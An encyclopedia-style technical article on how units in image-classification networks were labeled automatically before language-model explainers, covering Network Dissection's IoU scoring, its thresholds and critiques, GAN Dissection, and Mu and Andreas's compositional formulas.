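# Automatic neuron description in vision networks before language-model explainers

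## Units, activations and the work of reading them

Automatic neuron description is a set of techniques for describing in words the individual components of a neural network. In a network that sorts photographs into categories, such a technique might label one component "dog faces" and another "horizontal lines". The techniques are part of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Training produces these components, without anyone designing them, by adjusting millions of weights until the network's outputs are right. A person can learn very little from looking at the weights afterwards.

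The first program to label the components of image networks appeared in 2017. By 2023, general language models were starting to write the descriptions instead. The methods developed between those years differ considerably, but they all automate a job that researchers had done by hand, which was to look at pictures and guess what a component detects.

### What a unit computes

Most of the networks that researchers have labeled are convolutional. Such a network passes an image through a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes how each layer slides a set of learned filters over the output of the layer below and replaces every negative result with zero. Some layers also keep only the largest value in each small neighborhood, which is called max pooling. A filter is a small block of weights. At each position, the network multiplies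 the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products, so the result is large where the local pattern resembles the filter. Filters in the first layer work directly on pixels and detect edges and colors. Later filters work on the results of earlier ones, which allows the network to detect textures and then objects.

For every image, each filter produces a grid of numbers called its activation map. The filter and its map together are a channel, and most of this literature calls a channel a unit or neuron. In *Feature Visualization*, however, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) reserve "neuron" for a single position in the grid. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) built a tool that displays activation maps live from a webcam. The fifth convolutional layer of their network has 256 units, each with a map of 13 by 13 values,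 so the tool draws the layer as 256 small gray pictures. In the picture for unit 151, a bright patch follows a face around the frame. The unit responds to human, cat and lion faces, although "face" was not among the categories the network was trained to classify.

A map records how strongly a unit responded and where. Some labeling methods use the whole map. Others need one number per image, so they must summarize the map. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) averages it over all positions. Averaging is convenient, but it discards the location, and a strong response to one small object can have the same average as a faint response to the entire scene.

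Vision transformers, the other common type of image network, cut the image into patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers, and combine information across patches. Their main layers have no sliding filters, and their units are entries in these lists. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) labeled units in a transformer's fully connected layers, where each unit takes a weighted sum of all the values in its input list. The labeling method *LINE* (2026) works on transformer layers whose output is already one-dimensional, with a single value per unit, so there is no activation map to reduce to one number.

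The definition of a unit has since widened. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025), a unit can be any function that turns the network's input into a single number. This includes weighted combinations of neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active features.

### Reading units by eye

Neuroscientists had long studied single cells by looking for the stimulus that excites them. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) trace the approach to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat, recorded from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation. The experiment is far easier with an artificial network because a researcher can record every unit's response to any number of images. The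 images shown to the network are the probe set. The images or image regions that activate a unit most strongly are its exemplar set.

The most common way to interpret a unit was to look at its exemplar set. Zeiler and Fergus took a random selection of units and showed the nine image patches that activated each one most strongly. Beside each patch they put a reconstruction of the pattern that had activated the unit, made by running the layers backward from the activation to the pixels. The nine patches for one unit in the fifth layer seemed to have nothing in common, and only the reconstructions showed that the unit was responding to grass in the background. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, did not use reconstructions. They ranked about 10 million image regions by a single unit's activation and displayed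 the highest-ranked ones. Some units responded to people or text, and others to arrays of dots or shiny reflections.

Nguyen and colleagues list several problems with interpreting a unit from the images that activate it most. Each unit has to be run on a large collection of images, which may not include the informative ones. It is often unclear which part of an image matters. If a unit responds to a bird on a branch, the cause may be the bird or the branch. A handful of top images may also show only one of the several things that activate a unit. Yosinski and colleagues found this last problem in a unit whose top nine images were all dog faces. On webcam input, the unit also responded to flowers printed on a blanket, which nobody could have guessed from the nine images.

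The alternative was to manufacture the picture. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2009 under the name activation maximization. If $a(x)$ is the activation of a unit for image $x$, the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x a(x).$$

The procedure starts from random noise, computes how a small change to each pixel would alter the activation, nudges all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats:

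$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}.$$

The procedure uses gradients, as training does, but changes the image while the weights stay fixed. Without further constraints, it produces high-frequency static that activates the unit very strongly but doesn't look like anything recognizable. Researchers therefore subtracted a penalty $R(x)$ for unnatural images or blurred the image slightly at every step. Much of the work on the technique between 2009 and 2017 went into finding better penalties.

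Olah and colleagues stress that generated images help separate what causes a unit's response from what merely tends to appear alongside the cause. But each run tends to end at one extreme example, so it can miss other things the unit responds to. When Olah and colleagues forced several runs to differ from each other, they found that one unit responded to cats, foxes and cars. Whether the images are found or generated, somebody still has to look at them and describe in words what the unit responds to.

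### Object detectors in a scene network

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) used crowd workers to turn this kind of inspection into a measurement. They compared two networks with the same architecture. One had learned to recognize 1,000 kinds of object from 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. The other, Places-CNN, had learned to recognize 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million pictures, without any labels for the names or locations of objects.

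A preliminary test suggested that objects were important to the scene network's classifications. The researchers deleted segments from a correctly classified picture one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal weakened the classification least, until the classification failed. At that point, the bed remained in 87% of the bedroom pictures.

The researchers then had to find out which part of an image each unit was responding to. They ran 200,000 images through both networks and kept the ones that activated each unit most strongly. They covered part of each of these images with an 11-by-11-pixel patch, moved it through about 5,000 positions, and recorded how far the activation fell at each one. The positions where it fell sharply marked the region the unit was responding to. In the last pooling layer of Places-CNN, these regions measured about 72 pixels on a side, although the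 architecture would allow 195. The researchers could then cut the region out of each image and show workers only that.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw the top 60 image pieces for one unit. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the images that did not fit it, and assigned the theme to one of six levels: simple elements and colors, materials, surfaces, object parts, objects, or whole scenes. Three images that the unit did not respond to were mixed in as a check, and workers could not submit their answers without rejecting them. The unit's precision was the share of images that fitted the theme. The five layers studied have 96, 256, 384, 384 and 256 units, or 1,376 per network.

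Around 60% of the units in each layer had a precision above 75%. Colors and simple elements were most common in the early layers, and objects and scenes in the late ones. In the last pooling layer of Places-CNN, 141 of the 256 units (55%) detected objects. Fifteen of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each responding to a different type. The object network had fewer object detectors than the scene network at this depth, and 15 of its units detected dogs, which are common in ImageNet.

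Zhou and colleagues also asked why units detect some objects and not others. The number of units that detect an object correlated at 0.54 with how often the object occurs in scene photographs, and at 0.84 with how often it is the most useful object for telling scenes apart. This is decent evidence that the detectors reflect the task and not just how common the objects are in the photographs.

The 55% figure needs careful interpretation. A unit counts as a lamp detector because workers agreed on "lamp" for the 60 images that activated it most strongly. They were not shown images that activated it moderately, or images of lamps that did not activate it.

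### How long it takes to read a network

The cost of such a study is easy to estimate. Hernandez and colleagues later paid Mechanical Turk workers to describe units from exemplar sets of 15 images, and found that one description took about 30 seconds, for which they paid $0.08. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 64 units in its first layer and 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 at the ends of its four main stages, which makes 3,904. One person would need

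$$3{,}904 \times 30\ \text{s} = 117{,}120\ \text{s} \approx 32.5\ \text{hours}$$

to describe each of them once, or most of a working week. Hernandez and colleagues collected three descriptions per unit, and at that rate the total is about 98 hours and $937. If reading time grows with the number of pictures, the 60-image sets that Zhou and colleagues used would take one reader 130 hours. None of this includes the many channels inside the stages.

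Describing one network's units by hand is therefore tedious but affordable. Researchers who want to compare dozens of networks, or the same network at many points in its training, have to pay again each time. Thirty seconds is also only long enough to glance at the strongest responses. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three people check one description against every image in a probe set costs about $600. At that price, checking all 3,904 units would cost $2.3 million.

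### Taking the reader out

The researchers who automated neuron description said they wanted to remove the human work of interpreting units. In *Network Dissection*, the first automatic method, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) objected that visualizations reduce a network to images "which themselves must be interpreted", and set out to match units with labels "directly and automatically". In the longer journal version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) discussed the crowd-worker study and judged that human evaluation "is not scalable to increasingly large networks". Hernandez and colleagues complained that visualization leaves much of the interpreting to users. Oikarinen and Weng granted that manual inspection gives high-quality explanations but objected to the effort, and their own program labels five layers of ResNet-50 in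 four minutes.

Every one of these programs has the same five parts.

1. **A unit**, usually a channel, whose activations the program can record.
2. **A probe set** of images $x_1, \dots, x_N$. Some methods need images that people have already annotated, while others accept any pictures at all.
3. **A concept vocabulary or a text generator.** A vocabulary is a fixed list of candidate labels, such as the 20,000 common English words that Oikarinen and Weng use by default. A generator composes a phrase of its own.
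4. **A matching rule**, which scores how well a candidate text fits the unit's behavior.
5. **A label**, the text with the best score.

For methods with a vocabulary, the scheme fits in one line. Let $a_k$ be the list of unit $k$'s activations on the $N$ images, and let $c_t$ be a list of the same length that records how far concept $t$ is present in each image. The label is then

$$\text{label}(k) = \arg\max_{t}\; s(a_k, c_t),$$

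where $s$ is the matching rule. (Where a method works pixel by pixel, the lists have an entry for each pixel instead of each image.) Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give a toy case with six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit is active on the first three and silent on the rest. The concept "pet" has exactly the same pattern, "dog" misses the cat, and "animal" wrongly takes in the last three pictures. Any sensible rule should pick "pet", but if the vocabulary lacks that word the program has to settle for "dog" or "animal", and which one it prints depends on whether $s$ punishes omissions or excess more heavily.

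Methods with a text generator usually begin by shrinking the unit to its exemplar set. Hernandez and colleagues define this as

$$E_k = \{x : f_k(x) > \eta_k\},$$

the inputs $x$ for which the activation $f_k(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\eta_k$. In practice they keep the 15 images with the highest activations, along with a mask over each image that marks where the unit was active. The generator sees these masked images and nothing else about the unit, much like the crowd workers before it.

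## How Network Dissection matches units to labeled pixels

For Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues collected photographs in which people had already outlined and named the contents. A program compares those outlines with the places where a unit is active. The same annotations work for any number of networks, so crowd workers no longer have to look at new pictures for every unit of every network. The comparison treats each unit as if it were performing segmentation, the task of deciding for every pixel whether it belongs to a given thing, such as a lamp. The unit's label is the thing it segments best.

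### The Broden dataset

Bau and colleagues wanted labels for colors and textures as well as for objects and scenes, so they merged five existing collections. They named the result Broden, short for Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset. In their conference slides, Bau and colleagues put its size at 63,305 images. The labels fall into six categories:

| Category | Where the labels come from | Average images per concept | Concepts |
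|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | ADE and Pascal-Context | 491 | 584 |
| Scenes | ADE | 38 | 468 |
| Parts | ADE and Pascal-Part | 854 | 234 |
| Textures | Describable Textures Dataset | 140 | 47 |
| Materials | OpenSurfaces | 1,703 | 32 |
| Colors | Computed by a program | 59,250 | 11 |

These counts add up to 1,376, but Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,197 concepts, probably because some words appear in more than one category. A program, not a person, labeled the colors by assigning each pixel one of eleven common color names.

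The five collections used different words for the same things, so Bau and colleagues merged synonyms to give each concept one English word. They ignored distinctions of position such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 synonyms that were too general, such as "machine" for "car". They also dropped any concept with fewer than 10 images. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel labeled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part is labeled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Scene and texture labels apply to the whole image.

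Network Dissection can only choose labels from Broden. In the journal version, Zhou and colleagues give the example of a unit that detects the corner of a room, which Broden has no label for. A unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools may also go unlabeled, because the nearest label is "chair" and the unit covers too little of each chair to score well. The method also gives each unit only one concept, which *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating such labels, lists among the method's limitations.

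### From an activation map to a label

The program runs every Broden image through the network and records the unit's activation maps. In a layer with 13-by-13 maps, that makes about 10.7 million values for one unit. The program then finds the threshold $T_k$ that only the top 0.5% of unit $k$'s values exceed:

$$P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.$$

About 53,500 values pass the threshold, fewer than one per image on average. Because each unit has its own threshold, every unit counts as active on the same share of the dataset, regardless of how large its activations are.

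An activation map is much coarser than the annotations. The program enlarges it to their size by bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighboring grid points. The positions at or above $T_k$ form a mask $M_k(x)$, which marks where unit $k$ is active in image $x$. A second mask, $L_c(x)$, marks the pixels labeled with concept $c$. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in at least one of them:

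$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}.$$

The program adds up the pixels over all images before it divides, so each unit-concept pair has one score for the whole dataset. A photograph with a large lamp affects a unit's score for "lamp" more than a photograph with a small one.

Each unit gets a score for every concept. If its highest score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector and takes the highest-scoring concept as its label. Bau and colleagues do not explain how they chose 0.04, but they report that other cutoffs change the number of detectors in every network and leave the ranking of the networks stable. The settings became a convention, and *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) uses the same 0.5% activation threshold and 0.04 cutoff.

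Bau and colleagues summarize a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts that appear as labels. If nine units detect buildings, together they add one to this count.

### What a score of 0.04 requires

Suppose a dataset has 1,000,000 pixels. A unit is active on 5,000 of them, "lamp" covers 8,000, and the two sets share 1,000. The union is then 5,000 + 8,000 − 1,000 = 12,000 pixels, and

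$$\text{IoU} = \frac{1{,}000}{12{,}000} \approx 0.083.$$

This is twice the cutoff, so the unit passes as a lamp detector. But only 20% of its active pixels are on lamps, and it is active on only 12.5% of the lamp pixels. It would still pass if only 501 of its active pixels, about 10%, were on lamps.

A score of this size is still far above chance. A unit that was active in random places would share about 40 pixels with the lamps and score 0.003. Passing the threshold is therefore good evidence that the unit's activity is related to lamps, but weak evidence that the unit responds to little else. The coarse grid also lowers the score, because a 13-by-13 map can't match a lamp's outline even if the unit is active on every lamp.

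The fixed 0.5% also limits how high a score can go. Let $q$ be the share of all pixels that a concept covers, with $q > 0.005$. The overlap can be no larger than the unit's active share, which is 0.005, and the union can be no smaller than $q$. Therefore

$$\text{IoU} \le \frac{0.005}{q}.$$

For the score to exceed 0.04, $q$ must be below 0.125. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can never become a label, even for a unit that is active on nothing else. Below that point, the cutoff is much harder to reach for common concepts than for rare ones:

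| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of active pixels that must lie on the concept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 0.625 | 10% |
| 5% | 0.1 | 42% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | Cannot pass |

Colors are the category most affected. Eleven color names divide up all the pixels, so a color covers 9.1% of them on average. At that share the highest possible score is 0.055, and a unit needs about 74% of its active pixels on the color to pass. (Very rare concepts have the opposite problem. If a concept covers less than 0.02% of the pixels, the unit's own active area is so much larger that the score stays below 0.04.)

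This arithmetic helps to explain an experiment in the journal version. Zhou and colleagues varied the active share between 0.25% and 4% and found that looser thresholds gave more units generic labels such as colors and textures. One unit was sensitive to paintings and another to horses, but both matched "brown" best once the threshold was loose enough. Zhou and colleagues chose 0.5% because a tight threshold reveals the more specific concept. However, with an active share of $\tau$, the ceiling is $\tau/q$, so a looser threshold also raises the scores that common concepts can reach. At 4% the ceiling no longer rules out any concept. Whether a unit is labeled "horse" or "brown" therefore depends on the threshold as well as the unit.

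Real scores differ from the example in that the sums for each concept run only over images that have at least one label from the same category. Photographs from the texture collection have texture and color labels but no outlined objects. If one of them contains a lamp, the lamp is unlabeled, so it would be unfair to count the unit's response to it as an error. Leaving these images out can also hide real errors. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 active pixels in the example were in texture photographs without lamps. The program would ignore them, the union would shrink to 10,000, and the score would rise to 0.1. The ceiling also shifts, because a unit may be active on more or less than 0.5% of the pixels in the remaining images. Every image has color labels, so for colors the ceiling holds almost exactly as derived.

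### Checking the labels with people

To test whether people would accept the labels, Bau and colleagues used a scene-trained version of AlexNet, a 2012 network with five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5. They chose this version because workers in the 2014 study had already described its units. New raters on Mechanical Turk saw 15 images for each unit, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted, and answered yes or no when asked whether a given phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from people and others from Network Dissection, and the raters were not told which. The comparison included only units whose human description other raters had accepted as valid.

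| Layer | Units compared | Human phrases judged descriptive | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

Bau and colleagues describe the labels at the highest layer as comparable to human descriptions, which overstates the similarity given the gap of 20 percentage points. They attribute the poor result at conv1 to Broden's vocabulary, whose color and texture words could describe only a minority of the units there.

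Textures remained difficult in later layers too. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown by type of concept, raters accepted 39% of the program's labels for the 23 texture units at conv5, against 96% of the human phrases. For the 114 object units, they accepted 75% and 90%. The program did better than people only on the 21 scene units, by 86% to 81%, a difference of one unit. Some disagreements were about emphasis. For one conv4 unit, the program's label was "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and for another it was "chequered" where people saw windows.

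The 71% at conv5 is a share of the 194 units that people could describe, which makes about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer. As in the 2014 study, the raters saw only the images that activated each unit most strongly.

### Findings by layer, architecture and training task

Because a program had replaced the crowd workers, Bau and colleagues could compare many networks. In AlexNet, colors and textures made up most of the labels at conv1 and conv2, while more object and part detectors appeared at conv5. The crowd workers had found the same pattern. For the other comparisons, Bau and colleagues used the last convolutional layer, which contains most of the object and scene detectors.

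The journal version ranks the architectures by number of unique detectors, from most to fewest: ResNet, DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet, AlexNet. Bau and colleagues concluded that deeper networks appear to be more interpretable, but the networks also differ in width. The last convolutional layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and 256 in AlexNet, and a layer with more units has more chances to match a concept. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the count may favor large networks. When they divided it by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first.

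Network Dissection tested the effect of width by removing AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripling conv5 from 256 to 768 units. The wider network had many more unique detectors, although its classification accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. Some of ResNet's lead could therefore come from its width, but widening conv5 further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of unique detectors.

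The training images mattered as well. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a short workshop paper from 2017, counted the object detectors in four networks:

| Network | Training images | Units that detect objects | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet (objects) | 49 of 256 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places (scenes) | 81 of 256 | 40 |
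| ResNet | ImageNet (objects) | 858 of 2,048 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places (scenes) | 774 of 2,048 | 84 |

Scene training produced a wider variety of object detectors than ImageNet training in both architectures. Bau and colleagues suggest this is because a scene contains several objects that can each help identify it. But the scene-trained ResNet had fewer object-detecting units in total than the ImageNet-trained one. Its most common detector was for airplanes, while both ImageNet networks had more detectors for dogs than for anything else.

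Other networks were trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. These self-supervised networks had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colorize gray pictures had almost no color detectors, which makes sense because its input contained no color. Zhou and colleagues also trained a network from scratch to caption photographs, and many object detectors emerged in it.

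Bau and colleagues then retrained the scene version of AlexNet under different conditions. Different random starting weights led to similar numbers of detectors. Without dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Batch normalization, which rescales the activations at each layer, considerably reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Their explanation is that rescaling makes it easier for training to mix units together, and mixing units randomly also destroys most detectors.

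The program can also track a single unit through training. Object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, and one unit detected roads before it detected cars. When Zhou and colleagues continued training an ImageNet-trained AlexNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept. One of the other 117 changed from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. In 96 of those 117 units, the old and new concepts had a similar shape, texture or color, while only 13 units changed to a similar type of object. This suggests that visual resemblance often matters more than meaning when a unit changes its concept.

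### A segmentation model in place of human masks

Broden limits the method to images that people have annotated. This became a problem when researchers wanted to study generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn random numbers into realistic pictures, because nobody has outlined the objects in a picture that a network has just produced. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) replaced the human masks with the output of a segmentation model, a second network trained on annotated photographs to mark objects, parts and materials in new images.

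They also dropped the fixed 0.5%. For each pair of unit and concept, they picked the threshold at which knowing whether the unit was active gave the most information about whether a pixel belonged to the concept. This threshold maximizes the mutual information between the unit's mask and the concept's mask, divided by their joint entropy. The active area can then grow for a common object and shrink for a rare one, so the ceiling of $0.005/q$ no longer applies. One unit in a network that generates dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, and a unit in a living-room network matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

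In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) applied the segmentation model to image classifiers and returned to a fixed share, the top 1% of activations. They still required an IoU of at least 4% to report a match. Doubling the active share doubled the largest share of pixels a concept could cover and still qualify as a label, to 25%.

The vocabulary grew to 1,825 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and colors. Bau and colleagues generated most of the added parts by rule, defining four for each object as the top, bottom, left and right halves of the box around it. The new vocabulary leaves out textures and whole scenes, which Broden had included.

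In a test on VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers trained on 365 kinds of scene, the 512 units of the last convolutional layer matched 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colors. Two layers earlier, the units matched only 28 objects but slightly more parts, 25. The images were ordinary scene photographs from the network's validation set, and nobody had to outline the concepts in them by hand. The labeling model marks every image for every concept, so no image has to be skipped because it lacks labels in a category.

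But the masks are less reliable. On annotated images, the segmentation model's average IoU is 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. A unit's score therefore measures agreement with the model, including its mistakes. A unit that detected airplanes perfectly would score lower if the model missed some of them, and a unit that made the same mistakes as the model would score higher than it should. The 2020 scores are also not directly comparable with the 2017 ones, because the images, the masks and the threshold all changed.

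### Whether a labeled unit is a detector

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), most of them psychologists, objected to the word "detector" in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They argued that a detector should be active for most images of its object and for few other images. They judged units by two measures from signal detection, the study of how well a response separates targets from everything else. Recall, or the hit rate, is the share of target images that activate the unit above some threshold. Precision is the share of images above that threshold that show the target.

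The main example from Gale and colleagues is a unit in a fully connected layer of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, so it is more relevant to the crowd workers' notion of a detector than to Network Dissection. Of the 60 images that activate this unit most strongly, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which would easily qualify it as a detector by the 2014 standard. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the test set, and another 72 do not activate the unit at all. At the threshold that best separates Monarchs from other pictures, more than 99% of the images that activate the unit show something else.

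The 99% sounds worse than it is, because Monarchs are rare in the test. Gale and colleagues used 721,536 images, about 580 other images for every Monarch. A unit that found every Monarch and rejected 90% of the other images would still produce 58 false alarms for each Monarch. But the 5% recall means we can learn very little from the 60 strongest images about how the unit responds to Monarchs in general.

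For Network Dissection itself, Gale and colleagues retested units labeled as bus detectors, seven from VGG-16 and 42 from two versions of GoogLeNet. They used 100,000 ImageNet pictures, of which 300 showed buses, and looked at the 100 pictures that activated each unit most strongly. The best unit had 58 buses among its 100, and nine units had none. The results for three of the units show how loosely IoU and precision are related:

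| Network and training images | IoU for "bus" | Buses among the top 100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, scenes | 0.15 | 53 |
| GoogLeNet, scenes | 0.17 | 27 |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.11 | 0 |

The last of these had the highest bus score in its network. Such results are less surprising given the lamp example, since a unit can score 0.083 even when 80% of its active pixels are elsewhere. The change of images also matters, because some of ImageNet's hundreds of categories may activate a unit more strongly than anything in Broden does.

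The labels still corresponded to real differences in activation. The VGG-16 unit with 53 buses had an average activation of 157.6 for bus pictures and 15.2 for the rest. A random choice of 100 pictures would contain 0.3 buses on average. Gale and colleagues accept that such units respond to features more common in the labeled object than elsewhere, but they deny that this makes a unit an object detector.

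They call the choice of standard a matter of terminology, but offer one that they consider reasonable. At some threshold, the unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms. Their standard concerns whole images, but it can be translated into IoU. If $I$ is the overlap, $A$ the active area and $C$ the concept's area, the two conditions require $C < 2I$ and $A < 2I$. The union is then

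$$A + C - I < 3I,$$

so the IoU must be above 1/3, more than eight times the cutoff. The highest score among the examples in the 2017 slides is 0.327, for a unit in DenseNet. On the project page, where Bau and colleagues show some of the best units in three other networks, the highest is 0.293, for trains. Pixels are a harsher test than whole images, because a unit can find every bus and still cover only the wheels. Even so, 0.04 is a very low bar for the word "detector".

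*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023), a philosophical critique, makes similar complaints. It argues that the scores are unimpressive and that the cutoff is "surprisingly low" and unexplained. It also argues that the matching is far from one-to-one, since up to 37 units in ResNet share the label "airplane". These points are fair. But the workshop paper's counts contradict the critique's claim that only a small fraction of ResNet's units score above 4% for any concept. After ImageNet training, 858 of the 2,048 units pass for objects alone.

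Bau and colleagues' 2020 paper does not cite Gale and colleagues, but it contains a test of the same kind. Unit 150 of the VGG-16 scene network has the label "airplane" with an IoU of 9.0%. Bau and colleagues applied a simple threshold to the unit's highest activation in each picture to separate ImageNet's two airplane categories, airliners and warplanes, from its other 998. This gave a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of the share of airplane pictures accepted and the share of other pictures rejected. Guessing would give 50%. So a unit with a low IoU can still separate airplanes from other things quite well, in pictures from a different collection.

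However, the result does not refute Gale and colleagues, because balanced accuracy does not account for how rare airplanes are. If the threshold accepts 85.6% of airplane pictures and rejects 85.6% of the others, then among 100,000 ImageNet pictures, 200 of which show airplanes, it would accept about 171 airplane pictures and 14,400 others. Only about 1% of the accepted pictures would show an airplane.

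## Logical combinations of labeled concepts

A unit can get a low IoU because its activity follows no pattern people would recognize, or because no single word describes the pattern. Network Dissection can't tell these cases apart, since it tries one concept at a time. A word may be too narrow, like "bullring" for a unit that responds to many kinds of sports field, or too broad, like "water" for a unit that responds only to water that isn't blue. If a unit responds to both bookcases and fire stations, either word alone leaves out part of its behavior.

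Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, allowed a label to be a logical formula built with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scene photographs, and used the 1,105 concepts in the ADE part of Broden as their vocabulary. With one concept per unit, 15 units had the label "pool table" and 12 had "house", so the labels could not show how units with the same label differed.

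### Searching for a formula

As in Network Dissection, a unit's mask marks the 0.5% of positions where its activation is highest. The new step is to combine the concept masks pixel by pixel. OR marks the pixels that have either label, AND marks those that have both, and AND NOT removes the second concept's pixels from the first. Every formula $L$ therefore has its own mask, and its score for a unit is the IoU of the two masks, as before. For unit 483, the search found

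$$(\text{water OR river}) \text{ AND NOT blue}.$$

A pixel on a green river matches this formula, but a pixel on a blue lake or a gray road does not.

The difficulty is the number of formulas. With three different concepts and three ways to attach each new one, there are already

$$1{,}105 \times 1{,}104 \times 1{,}103 \times 3^2 \approx 1.2 \times 10^{10}$$

candidates for each unit. With ten concepts there are more than $10^{34}$. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which extends only a few promising formulas at a time:

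1. Score every single concept and keep the best 10.
2. Attach every concept to each of these 10 with OR, AND and AND NOT, which gives about 33,000 new formulas.
3. Score the new formulas, keep the best 10, and repeat until they reach the maximum length.

A search up to length 10 scores about 300,000 formulas. It can miss the best one because it drops any formula that scores poorly at first, even if a later addition would have made it the highest-scoring.

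Longer formulas match unit 106 more closely. Its best single concept, "bullring", has an IoU of 0.05, while a formula with three concepts scores 0.12 and one with ten scores 0.17. The ten-concept formula includes bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and stadiums, batter's boxes, and courts for volleyball, tennis and badminton, but excludes football fields and railings. The unit responds to sports grounds in general, including bullrings.

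### Reading 128 units by hand

Across the layer, mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten. Formulas with more than ten concepts added little improvement.

Mu and Andreas then examined whether units with several concepts had learned one general idea or were responding to unrelated things. They read the length-10 formulas for a random sample of 128 units and judged that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

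| Judgment | Units | Example of a short formula |
|---|---|---|
| Related words with a common appearance | 50 | aqueduct OR viaduct OR cloister |
| Unrelated words with a common appearance | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape |
| A concept with an exception | 10 | (water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| Polysemantic | 40 | bookcase OR fire station OR book |

Mu and Andreas saw vertical rails in cradles, buses and fire escapes, which otherwise have little in common. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the search had to express the concept by combining labels for objects that have them.

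The 31% figure is rough because sampling error alone is about seven percentage points in either direction, and the line between the second and fourth rows depends on what a reader notices. Mu and Andreas classed a unit with the formula "slum OR toilet OR pantry" as a detector of debris, and one with "cockpit OR wave OR viaduct" as a detector of dome-like things. A stricter reader might call both polysemantic. A reader who found a visual pattern common to bookcases and fire stations would move that unit out of the polysemantic group.

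### Closer fits and better explanations

The rise in mean IoU is weaker evidence than it looks, because raising the length limit can hardly lower the score. When no new concept would improve a formula, the search can repeat an old one, and the length-10 formula for unit 8 includes "vegetable garden" twice. Mu and Andreas report that the increase is statistically significant, but some increase was almost guaranteed. They also chose and scored each formula on the same images, so part of the increase may come from chance patterns in those images.

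For some units, the later concepts add almost nothing. Unit 0 scores 0.075 for "reception" and 0.106 for "reception OR work surface OR bar". The length-10 formula adds seven more concepts (two objects and five exclusions, among them desks, bottles and drawers) but raises the score by only 0.001, to 0.107. Unit 16's score rises from 0.031 to 0.064 and then 0.112 as its formula grows from an ice rink to a list that includes gyms, windmills and a subway corridor. The longer formula describes more of this unit's behavior, but Mu and Andreas count the unit as polysemantic.

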